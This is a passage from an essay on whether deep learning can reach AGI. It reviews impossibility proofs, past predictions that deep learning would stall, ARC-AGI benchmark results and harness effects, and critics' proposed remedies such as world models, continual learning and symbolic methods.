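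Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations, however impressive it looks. They draw the same conclusion about single abilities such as language and perception.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in the step that connects the two problems. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour. In the proof, her method instead receives examples from Hirahara's unknown source, which could be almost anything that a computer can generate quickly. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on such a source. It would then not solve Hirahara's problem, so there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can compute,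 but computer scientists had known that for decades.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to tasks other than reproducing human behaviour. Because nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which AlexNet did well in 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real data has structure, and learning methods have built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, that may suit it. For example, a convolutional network reuses the same weights across an image.

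Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing to human behaviour that is hard to learn. With pen and paper, people can carry out complicated procedures such as encryption, and nobody can learn to predict the output of a good code without its key. Guerzhoy replies that anyone making this argument would have to show that such cases matter. Being unable to guess a secret key is not a defect in an AI system. And if the data includes people's intermediate steps, the procedure may become much easier to learn, as parity does.

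Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier in many ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on any source, so their result doesn't show that the real problem is at least as hard. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite. Perhaps no inductive bias that people can discover will make human behaviour learnable, but nobody has shown this.

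Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026) make an even wider claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which restates their earlier book's argument that AGI is mathematically impossible. They hold that people, and the processes that show intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, on a computer or otherwise. They reject appeals to the universal approximation theorem and argue that rising benchmark scores owe much to leaked test questions and badly built tests.

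Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion depends on how closely a model has to match its subject. The weather is also a complex system that nobody can predict exactly, but forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan a voyage. Likewise, an AI system might be able to do most intellectual work without reproducing human behaviour. To rule that out, they would need to show that the work requires the kind of model they say is impossible. People do this work without exact models of their surroundings.

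### Which proofs survive new ingredients

The most durable proofs are about a task or about information, so they hold whatever architecture or training recipe a system uses. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. No learner can predict a message encrypted with a random key that is used once and kept secret. A memory of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information, which is why recurrent layers lose details of long texts. But these limits apply to people as well, so they do not show that AI will fall short of human ability.

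Proofs about one design remain true, but developers can abandon the design. One-layer perceptrons still cannot compute exclusive-or, but developers now use networks with hidden layers, which can. The time needed to get around a limit varies widely. The limits of the first perceptrons mattered in practice until people could train hidden layers, whereas language models were already writing out intermediate steps when Merrill and Sabharwal proved what a single pass cannot do.

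The theorem about single passes will also remain useful as architectures change. If a task really requires many steps in sequence, the system must perform them somewhere, whether in extra layers, a recurrent state, written working or a tool it calls. A future architecture may need less time or compute for those steps, but it cannot skip them. Forecasters can therefore expect hard sequential problems to keep requiring time and compute when the model answers, even if training becomes much more efficient.

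A proof that neural networks must fall short of human ability would have to cover networks that write out intermediate steps and use tools. It would also have to set a task that people can do and a standard that they meet. Van Rooij and colleagues attempted such a proof, but it has a gap where it should have described human behaviour mathematically. Filling that gap would require a precise description of what makes human behaviour hard to learn, which nobody has.

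## How have predictions that deep learning would stall turned out?

Critics have predicted limits to deep learning much more often than they have proved them, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check. To judge one fairly, we need to know which system the critic meant, what the critic thought would stop it and, if developers got past that obstacle, what they had changed. The sample should also include optimists' predictions, because some of those failed too.

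### Marcus's ten concerns

In *Deep Learning* (January 2018), Marcus listed ten concerns about the networks of the time, which mostly sorted images, sounds or sentences into categories. He worded most of the concerns as descriptions of deep learning "thus far", but he traced many to one fundamental problem. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example ended in 1, and when he gave the networks 15 they output 14. Adding layers didn't help. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between examples but cannot go beyond them, and that AGI would need symbolic methods as well.

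| Concern in 2018 | How it stands in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Training uses more than ever, but a trained model can use a new word after one definition | pretraining on text |
| Transfers poorly to altered situations | Much better, still uneven | pretraining, reinforcement learning |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Little trouble with ordinary sentences and code | transformer, pretraining |
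| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Largely overcome for everyday text | pretraining, human feedback, reasoning training |
| Is not transparent | Still true | – |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Models absorb a great deal from text, but engineers still cannot simply insert a law of physics | pretraining, search tools |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Disputed | – |
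| Presumes a stable world | Partly true, since the weights usually stay fixed after training | search tools |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Still true, though errors are rarer | human feedback, reasoning training |
| Is hard to engineer with | Still true, since developers cannot guarantee behaviour | – |

People will dispute some of these grades, but Marcus's predictions were most accurate about reliability and least accurate about ability. His clearest prediction about ability concerned common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or the pin. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer here and took such questions as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools are needed, along with deep learning". Chatbots have answered them easily for years. The improvement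 came from larger transformers, more text and training from human feedback, none of which is symbolic. Marcus had made his judgment even though, as he wrote, he knew of nobody who had tried deep learning on such questions.

### Two predictions from 2022

LeCun gave an unusually concrete example in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT, released that November, could correctly answer what happens to the object. It worked only with text, and its training data mostly predated the interview, so it probably hadn't learned the answer from him. People seldom state the rule outright, but they often write about trays, trolleys and spilled drinks, and a network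 can apparently work out the rule from that.

LeCun's example failed in less than a year, but his broader position was more moderate. ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence* reports that later in 2022 he called the leading approaches "necessary but not sufficient". A model's correct answer about a table doesn't refute that position or show that the model could control a robot that pushes a table.

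Marcus published his best-known prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He was writing about GPT-3 and larger models of the same kind. He argued that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them, and that the laws might not hold forever. He also cited studies in which bigger models hardly improved at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As an example, he described a test in which he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told GPT-3 about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

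Anyone who took the title literally would have been surprised by ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 a year later. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. This narrower claim has held up better, because developers did not rely on scaling alone but added human feedback and, in 2024, reasoning training. But Marcus also wrote in the essay that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, and what people could do with the models showed little sign of that over the next few years.

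### Chollet's dead end

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, designed a test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects. In June 2024, when Chollet co-founded a million-dollar prize for solving the test, the best AI system scored 34 percent and most people about 84 percent, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

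That month, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether the biggest model would reach 80 percent within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical". He described an LLM as a huge memory that retrieves and blends stored patterns, and said GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised no better. He said that if an LLM did reach 80 percent without training on data designed to anticipate the test, the field would quite possibly be on track for AGI.

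OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took six months. In December 2024 it scored 75.7 percent within the contest's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so o3 did not quite meet Chollet's condition. The version OpenAI released the following April used far less compute and scored about 53 percent.

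Chollet was wrong about the date but largely right about the obstacle, which was that most LLMs at the time did not change while they worked on a problem. The researcher Jack Cole had reached about 35 percent with a tiny language model by training it a little further on each puzzle before it answered, and Chollet said that without this step such models scored only 1 or 2 percent. Making models larger did not help much. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, a far larger model that OpenAI released in 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10 percent.

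In June 2024, Patel told Chollet that many believers in scaling agreed that models needed to adapt or think for longer at test time, but expected this to be fairly easy to add. Chollet replied, "It is everything." The two sides largely agreed on what was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that thinks for longer before answering, which supports the view that it would be fairly easy.

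### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet and his colleagues then made two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses more complex rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
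| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | best in the test's launch paper | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0%, in OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, in a revised table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
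| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's context management |

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not mean the same thing as the earlier ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level a model completes is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of one. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 percent for that level. The organisers planned to stop a model at five times the human count, so completing a level at all would earn at least 1/25, or 4 percent. Scores below 1 percent therefore meant that the first models completed hardly any levels. At the other end, a model could complete every level and still score 62.7 percent if it always used about 26 percent more actions than the human standard.

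"Humans solve 100 percent" is also easy to misread, because it describes people's combined results, and a typical person would solve less alone. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3.

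In the spring of 2026, the latest models' failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked deep. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to combine them to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the old arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

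ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels when it used OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, or how much Astra had practised on similar games. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still train it on thousands of imitations, as Chollet warned in 2024.

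One trend extrapolation did well. In July, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8 percent, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line would have AI systems saturating the benchmark by the end of the year. This took about two months with OpenAI's context management, but it has not happened yet with the standard harness.

### The model or the system?

Both results use the same weights, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent comes from the software around Astra. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

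OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much test settings can affect a model's score. The harness that ARC Prize used in July threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output to about a sixth.

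Chollet accepted this kind of help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to a harness that contains knowledge about the test, but not to general settings that any customer can use. A harness built for particular games can greatly inflate a model's score. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game with a harness hand-crafted for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

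By Chollet's standard, 99.9 percent is a legitimate result for the system OpenAI sells. But it is a poor number to compare with Sol's 7.8 percent, though many people did so. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's software at the lowest reasoning setting, but 62.7 percent with the standard harness at the highest. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving should compare Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 62.7 percent. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months, so better software explains only part of the progress.

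ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ordinary work often has neither.

### Optimists who were wrong

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. By March 2022, according to Nautilus, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's forecast was easy to check because it was about a specific job and had a deadline. It was wrong partly because reading scans is only some of a radiologist's work. The systems of the time mostly did not use the patient's history and could mistake dirt on an image for something real.

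The same year, Andrew Ng, another prominent deep learning researcher, suggested that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or in the near future. Marcus answered in 2018 that networks still mistook specially made plastic turtles for rifles, which no healthy person would do. Ng's rule described the tasks that deep learning was good at, but the networks were less reliable than it implied.

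Expectations for GPT-5 were also too high. Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, recalls that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had implied it might be AGI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a good reasoning model but clearly wasn't AGI, as Marcus had expected.

Altman did better with an earlier forecast that computers would be able to read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Marcus treated this forecast with scepticism in his 2022 essay. Chatbots now do both tasks every day, though not always well. The optimists Hinton, Ng and Altman were too confident about AI replacing people or reaching human reliability. The pessimists more often went wrong by naming a particular question or test that a network would fail.

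### Were the critics right about symbols?

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he points to reasoning models that write and run computer code, which is symbol manipulation in its purest form. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* reports his claim that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for example in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while saying in public that scaling is enough. A speaker at the World Science Festival similarly argued that most recent progress came from the harness, the software around the model, and that a harness full of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters "is really symbolic AI".

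In his 2022 essay, Marcus wrote that symbol manipulation requires both codes that stand for things and algebra-like operations that work on any value of a variable. By that definition, a Python interpreter or a proof checker plainly qualifies, but reinforcement learning, human feedback and better data do not. Written reasoning falls in between, because words are symbols but a neural network processes them without hand-written rules.

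The results are just as mixed. Code can help a great deal. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Strands Agents claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent with the standard harness, solved every level once it could search files and run scripts. This is a vendor's own result, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. But Astra reached 99.9 percent with no code interpreter, so solving these games doesn't require an explicit symbolic engine.

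In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record objects, rules and plans. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, gleem quotes Marcus calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He has a point, since Hinton and others had dismissed symbols for years. But a network trained by gradient descent produced the shorthand without anyone programming it, whereas Marcus had argued in 2018 that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques.

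He could answer that a network that learns to manipulate symbols is still manipulating symbols, and he has been consistent about this. In 2015 he told Hinton that one of Hinton's neural designs looked like a symbolic structure in disguise. But if learned symbols count, hardly any successful system could be evidence against the claim that AI needs symbols. The claim that deep learning will suffice is similarly hard to disprove if "deep learning" covers every network with gradient-trained layers. Both sides can describe Astra as a victory, and their descriptions don't lead to different forecasts.

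Other critics of Marcus concede that he named some of the right additions but say this does little to help predict when they would arrive. The record mostly supports these critics. Marcus had been calling for hybrids since at least 2001, and a forecaster who believed him would not have known whether to expect them in five years or fifty. AI systems handled LeCun's example after about ten months and reached Chollet's threshold after about six. They took about five years to answer the commonsense questions, and did so with additions that Marcus had not called for.

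A diagnosis can help predict when progress will come if someone has already built a working prototype of the remedy. By June 2024 Cole had shown that letting a small model adapt to each puzzle raised its score from almost nothing to about 35 percent. A forecaster who took Chollet's diagnosis seriously and noticed that the largest laboratories had barely tried this remedy on their best models had good reason to expect rapid progress. Chollet knew about Cole's result and still doubted that an LLM would reach 80 percent within a year.

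### What past failures show

Many people conclude from this history that, because deep learning kept doing things experts had said it could not do, we should expect the next such claim to fail too. Scott Alexander used a version of this argument in 2022, when he predicted that developers would soon fix the many flaws of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he points out that Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT models got wrong, and that later models soon got most of them right. Marcus replied that the newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

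The argument is a good reason to distrust lists of current mistakes. Critics find their examples by looking for questions that today's models get wrong, and many of these are just beyond what the models can do, so a modest improvement is enough to answer them. For the same reason, a fixed list is weak evidence about harder problems that nobody put on it.

*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises another objection. Chollet argued that some apparent progress came from companies paying people to write correct answers to known failures, so the model would still fail a slightly different question. The ARC tests can check this because their organisers keep the scoring puzzles secret. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, systems that had done well on the first test scored around 3 percent, and scores fell again to almost zero on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet was right both times that success on one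 test had not produced general ability. But models then improved on the new secret puzzles too, and faster each time. It took about five years for a model to reach 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to over 90 percent in about 14 months. If companies were only patching known failures, scores on unseen puzzles should have risen far less.

Even if every prediction that deep learning would stall had been wrong, that would not show that present methods are enough, because the methods changed along the way. For example, neither GPT-4o nor the much larger GPT-4.5 solved ARC-AGI-1, and solving it took a new kind of training. This history supports predicting that the family of methods will get past many obstacles, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the methods of 2026 can get past the remaining ones without further additions.

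The number of remaining obstacles also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires getting past five separate obstacles and that each has an 80 percent chance of falling within ten years. Someone who bet against the pessimists on each obstacle would expect to win four times out of five. If the obstacles were independent, though, the chance that all five fall in time would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

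or about one in three. The true chance could be higher, because one new method sometimes removes several obstacles at once, as reasoning training did for mathematics and for ARC puzzles. It could also be lower, if the hardest obstacle is one that no critic has yet named.

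## Who thinks current methods are not enough, and what do they say is missing?

AI models have passed many of the tests that critics set for them, but several prominent researchers still think current methods lack something essential. Most of these researchers no longer predict that progress will stop. The publication Transformer, which looked at companies trying other approaches, found little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, only a hunch that such a crude strategy cannot produce superintelligence. The researchers also disagree about what is missing, and most of the remedies they propose would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent.

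### Models of the world

LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will do. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He accepts that LLMs are becoming very good at writing code but says this will not lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered LLMs a dead end in July 2026.

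One way to build a world model is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video. But much of a frame is unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the frame instead. An encoder E turns what the camera sees now, x, into a list of numbers. A predictor P takes that list and a planned action a, and guesses the list for what the camera will see next, y. Training lowers

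error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, since the system never has to redraw them. The encoder could also reduce the error to zero by turning every image into the same list, so designers have to add a safeguard. To choose an action, a robot can run many possible sequences of actions through the predictor and pick the one that should end closest to its goal. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

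LeCun describes his approach as deep learning, and V-JEPA 2 uses transformers for its encoder and predictor. He objects to predicting words as the main way of learning about the world. There is little evidence yet that his alternative will do better at general intelligence. So far, systems of this kind plan only short, specific tasks, and AMI has not said when it will release its first world model.

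### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human data is approaching its limits in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that it cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. They pointed to AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error. They imagined agents that keep learning for years from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks.

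Sutton and Andrew Barto described a method for this kind of learning, called temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each situation s. After one step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and corrects the old estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ·V(s′) − V(s))

Here α is the learning rate, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent and, one move later, at 70 percent. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward yet, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 percent. The program can therefore learn before the game ends. In large systems, a neural network usually calculates V, so this method is also deep learning. LLM developers already use reinforcement learning, but mostly on tasks they have prepared in advance, and they normally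 freeze the weights before release.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification was a textbook deep learning problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they do, and these tasks may differ between laboratories. He expected AI companies to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought that reaching human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

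Patel and others also think AI needs far too much experience. A writer for Transformer learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or 130,000 times as much as the writer had. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a new driver has already spent years learning how objects move, and Waymo drove many of those miles to carry passengers. But even if the true ratio were a thousand times smaller, the car would need over a hundred times as much practice as the writer.

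Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, thinks the underlying problem is poor generalization. He compares today's models to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours, and he expects a student who does well after 100 hours to have the better career. In his view, scaling will keep improving models but something important will still be missing, so the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He has not disclosed how his company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to address this, so outsiders cannot assess his proposal.

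GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against these complaints, because it shows that an LLM can learn quickly within a session, at least when the rules are simple and fixed. But Patel wants a system that accumulates experience over months of varied work, which the games do not test.

### Explicit symbols

Some of the other critics disagree with Marcus's call for hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called such combinations "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One difficulty is that a rule either applies or does not, so, like the hard thresholds of early perceptrons, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Sutton objects to adding hand-made symbolic parts because he still thinks, as he argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods with plenty of computing power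 eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a recent symbolic system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that won an earlier contest, it reached 31.53 percent on a contest leaderboard. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a reason to make AI systems more symbolic, though they do not want to return to purely symbolic AI. The case for symbols is stronger on cost than on ability, since OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95 percent on the same kind of puzzle.

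Few critics reject neural networks altogether. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, comes close by arguing that deep neural networks in general are poor candidates for AGI. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II at a high level but could not handle unfamiliar maps. Such examples are fair criticisms of particular systems but weak evidence about networks with other architectures or training.

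### Would the remedies still be deep learning?

The table below shows whether each proposal counts as a current method under the narrow definition (text prediction alone), the middle one (LLMs with today's additions) and the broad one (anything trained with gradients).

| Who | What is missing | Proposed remedy | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | a model of the world | predict abstract states, then plan | no | no | yes |
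| Marcus | explicit symbols | combine networks with symbolic rules | no | partly, since LLMs can already run code | the network, but not the symbols |
| Sutskever | better generalization | not disclosed | no | unknown | probably |
| Sutton and Silver | learning from experience | agents that learn continually from results | no | partly | yes, in its likely form |
| Patel | learning on the job with little data | no specific method | no | possibly | probably |

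All five think that text prediction alone is insufficient, and hardly anyone building AI today disagrees. Only Marcus clearly asks for something outside the broad definition. The middle column is the most likely source of arguments about who was right. For example, if a company released an LLM that adjusted its own weights every night after a day's work, Patel could say that the company had added the missing part, while an enthusiast could say that LLMs had been enough all along.

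### A working alternative

Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, has built a model that does not write out its reasoning. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested a version with 150 million weights on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the ARC puzzle tests. The model reads the examples for a puzzle one at a time and updates a memory S after each:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

Here D_t is the example numbered t, and U is the trained update rule. The model then turns the new grid into a working state H, revises it several times with the help of the finished memory S, and converts the result into an answer:

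H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S)

The weights stay the same throughout. The repeated revisions serve as the steps of calculation that an LLM would get by writing out its working.

BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles, or 29.5 percent, with two attempts per puzzle. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on a GPU that costs $3 an hour, or $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's lightweight GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and cost about $0.008 per puzzle, roughly 11 times as much. However, Engdahl and colleagues also give a cost of $0.0027 for a run with the same score of 118, which would make Luna only about three times as expensive.

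They also tested the model on puzzles they generated after training had finished. In one set, the model had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect up to five bars, then got 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate comparison, adding one eight-bar example to the demonstrations raised the score on eight bars from 0 to 13 of 24. In another set, the number of markers determined how far to move a shape. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 puzzles when the examples had included that number and none of 120 when they had not. Marcus had complained since the 1990s that neural networks cannot go beyond their examples, and this new architecture failed even when the missing number lay between two that it had seen.

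Pathway's approach, which it calls "post-transformer", is still deep learning in the broad sense. BDH-CQ builds on the design in *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), which uses a form of linear attention, like the recurrent layers that have returned to many LLMs. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, that design performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation.

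Small transformers can also solve ARC puzzles cheaply. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming GPU. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a much higher score for a model with 75 million weights, half as many as BDH-CQ, though this is the company's own result. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* gives the scores and costs of the best large models.

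| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 or $0.0027, without training |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, lowest setting | 34.2% | $0.008, without training |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | about $0.0017, with training |
| Cognizant's transformer | about 76% | about $0.03, with training |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–98% | $0.5–0.6, without training |

The cost comparison is rough. The figures for the two small transformers divide the cost of the whole run by 400 puzzles, and Cognizant's assumes Pathway's price of $3 an hour. Vakde also trained his model on the examples from the test puzzles (though not on the answers), so it would need more training for a new set. BDH-CQ has the advantage that it can attempt a new puzzle at once. But if a small transformer can score higher at a similar price, much of BDH-CQ's low cost may come from specializing in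 one kind of puzzle.

Nobody has published results for BDH-CQ on language, mathematics or the harder ARC tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 19,000 times as many weights, and results from a small network are a poor guide to how a method will perform at that size. Engdahl and colleagues say early experiments with 1 to 600 billion weights follow scaling laws like the transformer's, but they give no data and keep important details of the design secret. Two co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the 29.5 percent score without access to the weights. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, as saying he had replicated it too. The score is therefore probably genuine, but it is little evidence of whether the design could replace LLMs.

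### Why additions to LLMs might be enough

People who expect LLMs to reach AGI can agree with much of this criticism and still expect developers to fill the gaps with further additions or find ways around them. For example, a company can train a model once to use spreadsheets and then offer that skill to millions of users, whereas every person has to learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company.

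He also points out that AI companies pay to train their models to use browsers and financial spreadsheets. If they expected the models to learn on the job soon, he says, this spending would be pointless, and if they don't expect it, AGI is not close. But a company that expects such learning in three years still has a good reason to teach spreadsheets now, because customers will pay for the skill in the meantime.

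Some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, expect LLMs to automate AI research first and then find whatever is missing. Patel considers this very implausible. People have tried to discover how general learning works for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will do it. However, a researcher does not need to have an ability to invent it. Evolution produced human learning without understanding anything, though it needed an enormous number of trials. AI research also consists largely of writing programs and measuring the results, which suits LLMs better than most jobs do. It is not yet known whether that is enough to produce a major new idea.

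Patel has stronger grounds for doubting that reinforcement learning will keep improving models at the same rate. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute to get an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next. Ord inferred this from a few published charts. The rapid gains of 2026 suggest that his estimate was too pessimistic or that the progress had other sources, and outsiders cannot tell which.

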